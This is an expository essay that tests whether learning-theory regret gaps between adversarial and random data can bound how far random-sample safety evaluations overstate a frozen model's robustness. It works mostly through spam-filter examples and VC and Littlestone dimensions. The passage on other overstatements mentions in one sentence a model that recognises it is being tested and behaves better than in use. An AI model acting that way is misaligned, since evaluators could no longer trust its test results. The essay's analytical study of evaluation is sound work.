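# Does the gap between adversarial and i.i.d. learning rates bound how far i.i.d. safety evaluations overstate robustness?

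## The two gaps and the proposed bound

Developers usually test an AI model before release by giving it a sample of inputs and counting how often it misbehaves. The count is a fair guide to how the model will do on more inputs of the same kind. But people who want the model to fail pick their inputs rather than sampling them at random, often after watching how it responded to earlier ones, and they can cause a far higher failure rate than the one in the test report. Anyone who reads the report as evidence of safety would want to know how large that difference can be.

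Learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs infer rules from examples, has a similar-looking contrast. Some rules are easy to learn from random examples but hard or impossible to learn when an opponent picks the examples, and theorists can often calculate how much harder. But if hostile examples make learning only slightly harder, it does not follow in general that hostile inputs make a model that has stopped learning perform only slightly worse. Seeing where this inference fails requires exact definitions of both quantities.

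### What a random test establishes

Take a frozen model $f$, meaning a model whose parameters do not change while anyone tests or attacks it. A spam filter will serve as the example: a mail provider trained it last year and has not touched it since. The evaluator has an evaluation distribution $D$, say the emails that reach the provider's customers in an ordinary month, and draws test emails from it i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), so that every email comes separately from the same $D$. Write $B$ for the set of inputs on which $f$ fails, here the emails that it sorts into the wrong folder. The i.i.d. failure rate is the probability of hitting that set by chance:

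$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}[x \in B].$$

A language model that samples its answers may answer the same prompt harmlessly nine times and harmfully the tenth, so each prompt has some probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this the prompt's elicitation probability. For such a model, $p$ is the average elicitation probability over $D$.

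The evaluator cannot observe $p$, only the share $\hat p$ of failures among $m$ tests. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two can be. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the version for sums of any independent bounded quantities; for $m$ tests that each end in a pass or a failure it becomes

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $m = 10{,}000$, the right-hand side is 5% at $\varepsilon \approx 0.0136$. An evaluator who sees 200 failures in 10,000 tests can therefore put $p$ between roughly 0.6% and 3.4% with at least 95% confidence.

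Hoeffding's inequality is loose when failures are rare, the case safety evaluators care about most. When a model passes every test, a direct calculation gives a much tighter bound. A model with failure rate $p$ passes $m$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^m$, which is at most $e^{-pm}$. This falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds $\ln 20/m$, and $\ln 20$ is about 3. So if there are no failures in $m$ tests, $p$ is at most about $3/m$ with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. For 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.03%, about forty times tighter than the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives.

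Drug regulators use the same rule when a side effect never appears in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups of patients, using the number of patients in the subgroup. If only 200 of the 10,000 test emails were in Portuguese, finding no failures bounds the failure rate on Portuguese email at about 1.5%, fifty times the bound for all email.

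These results are strong given how little they assume. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, identifies independent draws from $D$ as the only unverifiable assumption, and the guarantee holds regardless of what kind of model $f$ is or which set of models its developers picked it from. But the guarantee is about a rate, and a low rate can still mean many failures. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A failure rate of 0.0003 would produce 300,000 failures per billion queries, even without an attacker.

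### The overstatement

Now let someone choose the inputs. Fix a set $\mathcal{A}$ of attackers, and let $x_a$ be the input that attacker $a$ submits after whatever preparation the description of $\mathcal{A}$ permits. The adversarial failure rate is the highest failure probability that any of them can bring about, and the overstatement is its distance from the i.i.d. failure rate of the same frozen model:

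$$p_{\text{adv}} = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Pr[x_a \in B], \qquad \text{overstatement} = p_{\text{adv}} - p.$$

The overstatement depends almost entirely on $\mathcal{A}$. If its only member forwards ordinary mail at random, the overstatement is zero. If some member knows a single email that the filter missorts and can send it, $p_{\text{adv}}$ is 1 and the overstatement is $1-p$. For a filter with $p = 0.0003$, the overstatement can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.9997. A usable description of $\mathcal{A}$ must specify which inputs the attackers may send, what they know about the model and how often they may query it. If an attacker gets $k$ tries and needs only one to succeed, the description must also specify $k$, because the relevant probability is that at least one try succeeds.

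Test scores can make a model look better than it is for other reasons. Test items may have leaked into the training data, or developers may have repeatedly tuned the model against one test set. Either violates a condition of Langford's bound, that developers commit to the classifier without knowledge of the test examples. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it does in use, so the test inputs no longer represent the inputs it will meet. These problems make the evaluator's estimate of ordinary failure unreliable. The overstatement is separate because it is measured from the true $p$, and it would remain even if the test were free of these problems and endlessly long.

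### Regret and the learning-rate gap

Defining the other gap requires a spam filter that keeps learning. A learner is a procedure that makes a prediction, receives the correct answer and adjusts. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) sets up spam filtering this way. Each email becomes a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per dictionary word and a one wherever the word occurs in the email. A filter is a list of weights, one per word. It adds up the weights of the words present and classifies the email as valid if the total is positive and spam if it is negative. The hypothesis class $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of prediction rules that the learner chooses from or is compared against. Here it consists of all filters whose weights stay within some overall limit.

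Learning proceeds in rounds. In the version that Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, use, an adversary picks an email $x_t$ and its label $y_t$ and shows the learner the email, the learner announces a guess $\hat y_t$, and the adversary reveals the label. The regret after $T$ rounds is the learner's number of mistakes minus that of the best single rule in the class on the same emails:

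$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_t \ne y_t] \;-\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[h(x_t) \ne y_t].$$

Suppose the learner missorts 130 of 1,000 emails, and the best fixed list of weights, picked afterwards using all the correct answers, would have missorted 100. The regret is 30 mistakes, or 0.03 per round.

Regret subtracts the best rule's mistakes from the learner's because an adversary can make the raw count as high as possible. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) describes an adversary who waits for each prediction and then declares the opposite to be correct, so the learner errs every time. Regret against this adversary can still be large. If the class has just two rules, "always spam" and "always valid", one of them is right at least half the time, so the learner's regret is at least $T/2$. The bound improves if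 the learner can randomise and the adversary must fix each label before the learner's random draw. Shalev-Shwartz shows that some learner then keeps its expected regret against any finite class below $\sqrt{0.5\,T\ln|\mathcal{F}|}$. For the two-rule class and 10,000 emails, this limits expected regret to about 59 mistakes, compared with at least 5,000 against the first adversary.

A learning rate here is how fast the excess loss per example shrinks as the number of examples grows, not the step size of an optimizer. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, regret per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a hundred times as many emails cuts the excess loss per email by a factor of ten.

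How fast it can shrink depends on where the examples come from. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, treat i.i.d. and adversarial data as two ends of one scale. The game stays the same, but the limits on the adversary range from having to draw every example from one fixed distribution to having no restrictions. Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, get the same effect by having the adversary choose a distribution from a family $\mathcal{U}$ in each round. A family with one member gives the i.i.d. case, and the family of all distributions gives the fully adversarial one.

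Write $R_{\text{iid}}(T)$ and $R_{\text{adv}}(T)$ for the best regret that any learner can guarantee for the class $\mathcal{F}$ in these two cases. The learning-rate gap is

$$G_{\mathcal{F}}(T) = \frac{R_{\text{adv}}(T) - R_{\text{iid}}(T)}{T}.$$

The sizes of the two terms are largely determined by two measures of a class's richness: its VC dimension for i.i.d. data and its Littlestone dimension for adversarial data. The gap vanishes as $T$ grows for some classes but persists for others, including some very simple ones.

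### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Both gaps compare random inputs with adversarial ones, but "adversarial" means something different in each, and it has a third meaning in work on image classifiers.

In learning theory, the adversary supplies the training stream. For example, a spammer sees which messages got through and writes the next one accordingly, while the provider corrects the filter after every mistake. Alon and colleagues call this kind of adversary adaptive and distinguish it from an oblivious one, who fixes the whole sequence in advance. Against either, the learner keeps learning, and its regret counts mistakes on the examples the adversary supplied. In data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker tampers with part of the training data, and the damage typically shows once the model is in use. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes data poisoning as a training-time attack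 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

In much of the research on adversarial examples, the attacker slightly alters a test input drawn at random from the data distribution, and cannot choose which input to start from. For the spam filter, that means taking a random piece of incoming spam and swapping a few words. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace this setup to the finding that pixel changes too small for a person to notice could make a good image classifier mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly.

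The remaining kind of attacker searches for failures of a frozen model and may submit any input. Gilmer and colleagues note that security researchers had long distinguished spammers who must get one particular message past a filter from those who only need to get any message past it. The second kind of spammer can write from scratch and keep trying until a message gets through. People who type one prompt after another into a chatbot until it gives a forbidden answer are doing the same, and NIST lists direct prompting among the attacks on generative models. Evaluators who worry about misuse usually have this kind of attacker in mind when they ask for an adversarial failure rate.

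The training stream and the search differ most in which side can still respond to the other. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to go first, because an attack method devised without reference to the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. The learner in the regret game can respond after every round, but a frozen model is fixed before the search begins and cannot respond to it.

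### The proposed bound

The proposal under examination ties the two gaps together. For a frozen model $f$ that a learner picked from a class $\mathcal{F}$ after $T$ examples,

$$\underbrace{p_{\text{adv}} - p}_{\text{overstatement of } f} \;\le\; C \times \underbrace{\left(\frac{R_{\text{adv}}(T)}{T} - \frac{R_{\text{iid}}(T)}{T}\right)}_{\text{learning-rate gap of } \mathcal{F}}.$$

The constant $C$ must be the same for all models, classes and values of $T$. If it could vary, setting it to 1 divided by the gap would make the right-hand side equal 1, and the inequality would hold for every model because no overstatement exceeds 1.

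The bound is appealing because evaluators badly want to know the left-hand side but can only estimate it from below, by attacking the model and recording what works. There may always be a better attack that nobody has tried. Someone who knew the class and the number of training examples could calculate the right-hand side without running any attacks, and the answer would cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

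For many classes the answer would also be reassuring. Alon and colleagues proved that the best adversarial regret for a class of Littlestone dimension $d$ grows as $\sqrt{dT}$, up to a constant factor. If that constant is 1, then with $d = 10$ and a million examples the regret per example is $\sqrt{d/T}$, or about 0.003. If $C$ is also 1, no attacker could push the filter's failure rate more than about a third of a percentage point above its test result. *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality (2009)* notes that guarantees for adversarial data often resemble those for random data, and quotes the learning theorist Vladimir Vovk's observation that for some important problems the adversarial ones are "only a tiny amount worse".

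Bounding the overstatement is different from predicting it, because a bound must hold for every model and attacker it covers. A single frozen model whose overstatement is more than $C$ times the gap refutes the bound for that $C$, and a series of models for which the ratio of overstatement to gap grows without limit refutes it for every $C$. A true bound is still useless whenever its right-hand side exceeds 1.

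A prediction can be useful even if it sometimes misses, as long as we know roughly how often and by how much. For example, Jones and colleagues used a sample of 900 queries to forecast how a language model would behave over 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. When they tested how well they could forecast the single most dangerous query, the estimate was too low 34% of the time. These forecasts are not guarantees, but a developer could still use them to decide how much more testing to do. The learning-rate gap would be useful in the same way only if attackers could generally break models from classes with larger gaps more easily. That could be true even if the inequality is false.

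## Learning from random and from adversarial data

The VC and Littlestone dimensions largely determine the two terms of the learning-rate gap, and they are easiest to compare on a simple spam filter. Every email gets a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the filter marks it as spam if the score is above a cut-off $\theta$. Learning theorists call these filters thresholds, and the class of thresholds contains one for every possible $\theta$.

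### Random examples

A class shatters a set of inputs if, however the inputs are labeled, some rule in the class reproduces those labels exactly. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter any single email, because the cut-off can lie above or below its score. They cannot shatter two emails, because no cut-off marks an email with a score of 0.3 as spam and one with a score of 0.7 as valid. The class therefore has VC dimension 1. Filters with a lower and an upper cut-off, which mark an email as spam if its score falls between them, have VC dimension 2.

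VC dimension matters because it limits how many labellings a class can produce, and a class with few labellings is unlikely to match a sample by luck. There are more than a million ways to sort 20 emails into spam and valid, but thresholds produce only 21 of them, one for each place where the cut-off can fall among the scores. For a class of VC dimension $d$ and $n \ge d$ inputs, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of labellings to $(en/d)^d$, which grows far more slowly than $2^n$, the number of possible labellings.

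Rademacher complexity measures this luck directly. Write $f(x) = +1$ for spam and $-1$ for valid, draw $n$ emails $X_1, \dots, X_n$ from a distribution $P$, and label each with a coin flip $\epsilon_t = \pm 1$. The labels are pure noise, so a rule that agrees with them has only overfitted. The complexity is the average agreement of the best-fitting rule, under the worst distribution. As Dawid and Tewari (2022), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, define it, this is

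$$\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\sup_P \; \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big(\epsilon_1 f(X_1) + \dots + \epsilon_n f(X_n)\big).$$

A value of 1 means the class can fit any noise. For thresholds on 10,000 emails with distinct scores, the value is about 0.016, so even the best-fitting cut-off agrees with only about 50.8% of the coin flips.

Dawid and Tewari restate a central theorem that a class can be learned from random examples if and only if its VC dimension is finite, or equivalently, if and only if its Rademacher complexity goes to zero. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks whichever rule makes the fewest errors on the examples so far, is enough to learn any such class. According to Alon and colleagues, a learner needs on the order of $(\mathrm{VC} + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule with probability $1-\delta$.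 Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the i.i.d. rate, an excess error of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{VC}/n}$ after $n$ examples.

No learner can beat this rate in general. Suppose we draw $n$ times at random from $d$ emails that the class shatters, and label each draw with a coin flip. Any learner gets half the labels wrong on average. But each email turns up about $n/d$ times, and by chance one of its two labels will be in the majority. Since the class shatters the set, it contains a rule that picks the majority label for every email. That rule makes about $0.4\sqrt{n/d}$ fewer mistakes per email than the learner, or $0.4\sqrt{dn}$ fewer in all.

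Learning is faster if some rule in the class makes no mistakes. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) cites a 2016 result of Steve Hanneke for this case. It shows that after training on $T$ random examples, the best learner's expected number of mistakes on $T$ new ones is proportional to the VC dimension and does not grow with $T$. The error per example therefore shrinks like $\mathrm{VC}/T$ instead of $\sqrt{\mathrm{VC}/T}$.

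### Adversarial examples

An adversary can choose each email in the light of the labels so far, so a fixed set of inputs no longer describes everything the learner might face. A tree does. Put the adversary's opening email at the root. If its label turns out to be $-1$, the game moves to the left child, which holds one possible next email, and if the label is $+1$, it moves to the right child, which may hold a different one. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to the bottom, some single rule agrees with all the labels along the path. Writing $\mathbf{x}_t(\epsilon_{1:t-1})$ for the email at level $t$ after the labels $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_{t-1}$, this means

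$$\forall \epsilon \in \{\pm 1\}^n \;\; \exists f \in \mathcal{F} \;\; \text{such that} \;\; f(\mathbf{x}_t(\epsilon_{1:t-1})) = \epsilon_t \;\text{ for all } t.$$

The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters. Such a tree is also called a mistake tree because an adversary can use it to force mistakes. The adversary shows the learner the email at the root, waits for a guess, declares the opposite label correct, and repeats this at the child for that label. In a tree of depth $d$, the learner makes $d$ mistakes in a row, even though some rule in the class labels all $d$ emails correctly.

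Littlestone also found a learner that never makes more than $d$ mistakes when some rule is perfect. For each new email, it divides the rules still consistent with the past into those that answer "spam" and those that answer "valid", and gives the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension $d$, because the adversary could then place this email on top of two shattered trees of depth $d$ and get one of depth $d+1$. So whenever the learner is wrong, the remaining rules have a smaller dimension than before, and this can happen at most $d$ times.

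The Littlestone dimension becomes the VC dimension if every node on the same level of the tree must hold the same email. The adversary's questions then cannot depend on earlier labels, so the tree reduces to a list of emails. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this definition, which makes it clear that the VC dimension can never exceed the Littlestone dimension.

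Rademacher complexity extends to trees in the same way. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, use the sequential Rademacher complexity

$$\mathfrak{R}^{\text{seq}}_T(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{T}\,\sup_{\mathbf{x}} \; \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big(\epsilon_1 f(\mathbf{x}_1) + \epsilon_2 f(\mathbf{x}_2(\epsilon_1)) + \dots + \epsilon_T f(\mathbf{x}_T(\epsilon_{1:T-1}))\big),$$

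where the outer supremum runs over all trees of depth $T$. The only change from the i.i.d. formula is that each coin flip now influences which emails come later. This quantity fixes the adversarial rate almost exactly. Block, Dagan and Rakhlin (2021), in *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning*, note that for mistakes, and also for absolute error, the best achievable regret per round equals it up to a factor of 2.

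When no rule in the class is perfect, the coin-flip argument for random data carries over to the tree. The adversary shows the root email $T/d$ times with coin-flip labels, moves to the child that matches the majority, and repeats this for $d$ levels. Some rule agrees with every majority, so it beats any learner by about $0.4\sqrt{dT}$ mistakes, where $d$ is now the Littlestone dimension. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz proved a lower bound of this order in 2009, but their upper bound was larger by a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$. The $\sqrt{dT}$ result of Alon and colleagues closed that gap twelve years later. In the notation of the learning-rate gap, and up to constant factors, the two terms are therefore

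$$\frac{R_{\text{iid}}(T)}{T} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}}{T}}, \qquad \frac{R_{\text{adv}}(T)}{T} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Ldim}}{T}}.$$

Both formulas hold only when $T$ is larger than the relevant dimension. If the adversary's tree is deeper than the number of rounds, the adversary can keep the learner from doing better than guessing throughout.

### Learning a cut-off

Suppose some cut-off sorts every email correctly and the learner has to find it. If the emails are random, the learner can simply set its cut-off at the highest score it has seen on a valid email. It then errs only if the next email is valid and scores higher than every valid email before it. After $n$ emails, the next is one of $n+1$ in random order, so the chance that it is the highest-scoring valid email is at most $1/(n+1)$. The error rate after 10,000 emails is therefore at most 0.01%. Over a million emails,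 the learner can expect at most about 14 mistakes, most of them early on.

Now an adversary chooses the emails. At the start the cut-off could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the adversary sends an email with a score of 0.5. Suppose the learner guesses "spam". The adversary announces that the email was valid, which puts the cut-off between 0.5 and 1. The next email scores 0.75. If the learner guesses "valid", the adversary announces "spam", which puts the cut-off between 0.5 and 0.75, and the next email scores 0.625. Each email's score is the midpoint of the range where the cut-off could still be, so both labels are possible and the adversary can always make the learner wrong. After $k$ emails this range has length $2^{-k}$, and every cut-off inside it classifies all $k$ emails correctly.

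On the real line, the adversary can keep choosing midpoints forever, so the Littlestone dimension of thresholds is infinite. Their sequential Rademacher complexity is 1 for every $T$, since on the tree of midpoints some cut-off matches any sequence of coin flips. A learner that guesses each label by flipping a coin is wrong only half the time on average, but no learner can do better if the adversary also chooses the labels with coin flips. Regret per round therefore stays at 1/2 however long the game lasts, while i.i.d. regret per round goes to zero. The learning-rate gap for real thresholds thus tends to 1/2, and the ratio of the two rates grows without limit.

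The adversary can do this without watching the learner. Chase, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* that the adversary can pick a random path through the tree before the game, write down the emails and labels along it, and present them one at a time. A randomised learner still makes $d/2$ mistakes on average in a tree of depth $d$. Hiding the filter's decisions from spammers would therefore not help a mail provider against such a sequence.

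The adversary does need precision, because after 20 emails it must be able to write a message whose score is right to about one part in a million. If the possible cut-offs form a finite grid, the game ends when only one is left. With $2^{20}$ cut-offs (a little over a million), each question leaves at best half of them in play, so one remains after 20 questions. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, give a short proof that a grid of $c$ cut-offs has Littlestone dimension exactly $\lfloor \log_2 c \rfloor$. Each question splits the remaining cut-offs into two runs of neighbours. The learner predicts the label that fits the longer run, so an adversary that contradicts it keeps at most half of the cut-offs. A computer that stores cut-offs in 64 bits can represent at most $2^{64}$ of them, so the dimension of such a class is at most 64.

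The grid changes the learning problem completely, though no user of the filter would notice the difference. Twenty mistakes in a million emails is an error rate of 0.002%. If no cut-off is perfect, the adversarial regret is of order $\sqrt{20T}$, against $\sqrt{T}$ for random data, a ratio of about 4.5 before constants. Regret per email still goes to zero in both cases. Noise has a similar effect. In their 2011 work on restricted adversaries, Rakhlin and colleagues showed that adding exponentially small random noise to each input the adversary picks makes half-spaces learnable. Half-spaces are the many-dimensional version of thresholds, in which a flat boundary separates spam from valid email.

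### How the gap varies between classes

For filters with two cut-offs, the gap between the VC and Littlestone dimensions grows as the grid gets finer. For an interval on $2^{20}$ points, the exact formula of Daga and Ramu gives 38 mistakes, against a VC dimension of 2. Two separate binary searches, one for each end, would suggest about 40. They also found that the obvious learner, which waits for one positive example and then searches for both ends, is slightly worse than optimal. On seven points, an adversary can force it to make five mistakes, while an optimal learner makes at most four. For unions of $j$ intervals on $m$ points, the VC dimension is $2j$ however many points there are, while the Littlestone dimension is about $2j\log_2(m/j)$, which rises by about $2j$ each time the number of points doubles.

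For other classes the two dimensions have the same order of magnitude, and adversarial data are harder by at most a constant factor. Alon and colleagues' examples include lines in the plane and Hamming balls, which are sets of strings that differ from a given string in at most a fixed number of places.

The best-known case of agreement involves predictors that output a number instead of a yes or no. Let the input be a vector $x$ of length at most $G$, and let the predictor compute the inner product $\langle w, x\rangle$ for a weight vector $w$ of length at most $D$. To find the sequential Rademacher complexity, we need the largest agreement between such a predictor and a sequence of coin flips. The best $w$ points in the direction of $\sum_t \epsilon_t \mathbf{x}_t(\epsilon)$, so

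$$\sup_{\|w\| \le D} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T \epsilon_t \langle w, \mathbf{x}_t(\epsilon)\rangle = \frac{D}{T}\,\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^T \epsilon_t \mathbf{x}_t(\epsilon)\Big\|.$$

Squaring the norm produces terms of the form $\epsilon_s\epsilon_t\langle \mathbf{x}_s(\epsilon), \mathbf{x}_t(\epsilon)\rangle$. Take $s < t$. Earlier flips determine both vectors and $\epsilon_s$, while $\epsilon_t$ is a fresh flip with mean zero, so the term averages to zero. Only the squared lengths remain:

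$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^T \epsilon_t \mathbf{x}_t(\epsilon)\Big\|^2 = \sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}_t(\epsilon)\|^2 \le G^2 T.$$

The sequential complexity is therefore at most $DG/\sqrt{T}$. The calculation would be the same for a fixed list of inputs, so the adversary's ability to choose later inputs in response to earlier labels does not affect this bound.

Suppose the loss is convex and $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ when the prediction changes by 1. Rakhlin and colleagues prove that regret per round is then at most $2L$ times the sequential complexity, so total regret is at most $2LDG\sqrt{T}$. Random data can cause nearly as much regret. For example, suppose the loss is absolute error, so $L = 1$, and $DG = 1$. If the learner sees the same input every round and the correct answer is a coin flip of $\pm 1$, the best $w$ in hindsight beats any learner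 by $0.8\sqrt{T}$ on average. The adversarial bound is $2\sqrt{T}$, so adversarial regret is at most about 2.5 times i.i.d. regret, in any number of dimensions. After a million examples, the learning-rate gap is at most 0.0012.

The agreement depends on the loss as well as on the class. If the filter outputs only whether $\langle w, x\rangle$ is positive and the loss counts mistakes, the same predictors become half-spaces, which contain thresholds and so have infinite Littlestone dimension. Rakhlin and colleagues illustrate the difference with ramps, which are thresholds whose output falls gradually from 1 to 0 over a short interval instead of jumping. Ramps with a fixed maximum slope are learnable against an adversary because, once bisection has made the undecided range tiny, all the remaining ramps make nearly the same prediction, and choosing the wrong one adds almost no loss. With a jump,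 every mistake adds the same loss, however small the range has become.

Another result in the same paper covers an intermediate case for learners that must give yes-or-no answers. If some linear filter $w$ sorts every email $x$ correctly with a margin $\gamma$, meaning $|\langle w, x\rangle| \ge \gamma$, then the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most roughly $\sqrt{T}/\gamma$, ignoring logarithmic factors. To bisect, an adversary has to send emails near the boundary, and the margin rules those out.

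Rakhlin and colleagues extend the calculation to neural networks whose weights stay within a limit. For a fixed number of layers, the sequential complexity again falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, so these networks are in principle learnable from adversarial data if the loss is Lipschitz. But at a million rounds, each extra layer multiplies the bound by more than 10,000, even if the absolute values of the layer's weights sum to only 1 and its activation function has slope at most 1. The bound therefore shows how regret scales with $T$ but is too large to give a useful estimate of its size.

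Squared error can do better than $1/\sqrt{T}$, for adversarial as well as random data. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2014), in *Online Nonparametric Regression*, measure a class by how many representative functions it takes to approximate all the others to within $\beta$ along every path of a tree. If the logarithm of that number grows like $\beta^{-p}$, the best regret per round after $n$ rounds is of order

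$$n^{-2/(2+p)} \;\text{ for } p < 2, \qquad n^{-1/p} \;\text{ for } p > 2.$$

Functions of one variable with bounded slope have $p = 1$, so their regret per round falls like $n^{-2/3}$. Ignoring constants, the regret per round after a million examples is 0.0001, compared with 0.001 at a $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate. The curvature of squared error makes the rate faster, but it no longer helps when $p > 2$.

These are the same exponents that hold for i.i.d. data. The adversarial and i.i.d. rates match up to logarithmic factors whenever the sequential Rademacher complexity of the class behaves like the classical one. Rakhlin and Sridharan call this a mild assumption, and for smooth functions it is. Thresholds violate it as badly as possible, because their classical complexity shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ while their sequential complexity stays at 1. So the theorem rules out a gap only for classes that satisfy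 the assumption, and anyone applying it to a new class must still work out the sequential complexity.

### From adversarial guarantees to i.i.d. ones

The learning-rate gap is never negative, because an adversary who can send anything can also send random emails. A learner with low regret against every adversary therefore also has low regret on random data. Online-to-batch conversion turns such a learner into a single fixed rule with low error on new examples.

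Run the learner on $n$ random examples and keep a copy of the rule it holds before each one, $f_0, \dots, f_{n-1}$. The learner chose $f_{t-1}$ before it saw example $t$, so its expected loss on that example is just its true error rate, $\mathrm{err}(f_{t-1})$. Averaging over all the rounds and applying the regret bound gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{err}(f_{t-1})\big] \;\le\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{F}} \mathrm{err}(h) + \frac{R_{\text{adv}}(n)}{n}.$$

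A copy chosen at random from the $n$ copies has an expected error equal to the average on the left. For the class with two rules, "always spam" and "always valid", regret over 10,000 emails was at most about 59. The expected error of a randomly chosen copy on new emails from the same distribution is therefore at most 0.6 percentage points above the better rule's.

When some rule in the class is perfect, the conversion needs on the order of $(\mathrm{Ldim} + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples to reach error $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* notes that this is no improvement with two labels, because Hanneke's i.i.d. bound has the same form but replaces $\mathrm{Ldim}$ with the smaller VC dimension. The conversion becomes useful with more than two labels, where VC dimension is undefined. For squared error,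 Rakhlin and Sridharan recovered the known i.i.d. rates by converting their adversarial ones, so the conversion loses almost nothing in that setting.

The conversion does not work in reverse. The cut-off learner makes about 14 mistakes on a million random emails, but it misclassifies every email chosen by a bisecting adversary. When emails are random, earlier ones are informative about later ones. Livni and Singla (2026) observe in *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* that the first half of an adversarial sequence may look nothing like the second.

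Learning methods do not carry over either, even for classes that are learnable in both settings. Dawid and Tewari point out that ERM, which learns every class that is learnable from i.i.d. data, can fail against an adversary on a class of finite Littlestone dimension. Suppose there are infinitely many different emails, and each rule in the class marks exactly one of them as spam. A learner that answers "valid" until its first mistake knows the rule from then on. ERM instead picks a rule that fits the past emails, and that rule marks a particular email as spam. The adversary sends that email, labels it valid, and does the same with the next rule ERM picks. ERM therefore errs in every round, although the class has Littlestone dimension 1.

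### When the learner knows the inputs in advance

An adversary in the regret game controls both the inputs (the emails) and their labels. In 2011, Rakhlin and colleagues studied a version in which the adversary chooses the labels but the inputs are drawn from a fixed distribution. Learning was then about as easy as with fully random data, so the difficulty depends on how the inputs arise, whatever the adversary does with the labels.

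The adversary's inputs also do much less harm if the learner sees the whole list before it starts predicting, a setting called transductive online learning. Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023), in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning*, give the example of an airport that knows its flight schedule months ahead but has to guess each day whether passport control will be busy. They assume that some rule in the class labels every input correctly, and prove that the number of mistakes the adversary can force over $n$ inputs follows one of three patterns. It equals $n$ if the VC dimension is infinite, grows like $\log n$ if the VC dimension is finite but the Littlestone dimension is not, and stays below a constant if both are finite.

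Thresholds on the real line are in the logarithmic case. If the learner knows the $n$ scores in advance, all cut-offs between two neighbouring scores have the same effect, so only $n+1$ labellings are possible. The learner can use the halving algorithm, which predicts the label that most of the remaining labellings assign. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most $\log_2(n+1)$ mistakes. For any class of VC dimension $d$, Hanneke and colleagues combine halving with the Sauer–Shelah lemma to get a bound of order $d\log(n/d)$.

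The adversary can force about that many mistakes on thresholds by listing the midpoint first, then the two quarter points, then the four odd eighths, and so on. After each batch, the undecided range contains exactly one score from the next batch, and the adversary can contradict the learner there. With $2^{20}-1$ scores, the learner makes 20 mistakes, whereas without the list it would have made more than a million.

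If no rule is perfect, knowing the inputs in advance reduces regret to between $\sqrt{\mathrm{VC}\cdot n}$ and $\sqrt{\mathrm{VC}\cdot n\log n}$, up to constants, and these bounds don't depend on the Littlestone dimension. For thresholds on the real line, the learning-rate gap that would otherwise stay at 1/2 therefore disappears as $n$ grows, even though the adversary still picks every email and label.

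Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour asked in 1995 how far the constant can fall below the Littlestone dimension when that dimension is finite. They showed that every class of Littlestone dimension $d$ forces the learner to make at least on the order of $\log\log d$ mistakes. Later work raised this lower bound to $\sqrt{\log d}$ and then to $\log d$, but the best example of a class where the list helps still required up to $2d/3$ mistakes. Chase and colleagues closed this gap by showing that every class forces at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ mistakes and that, for every $d$, some class requires no more than that. Ignoring constant factors, knowing the inputs can therefore reduce 10,000 mistakes to about 100, but no lower.

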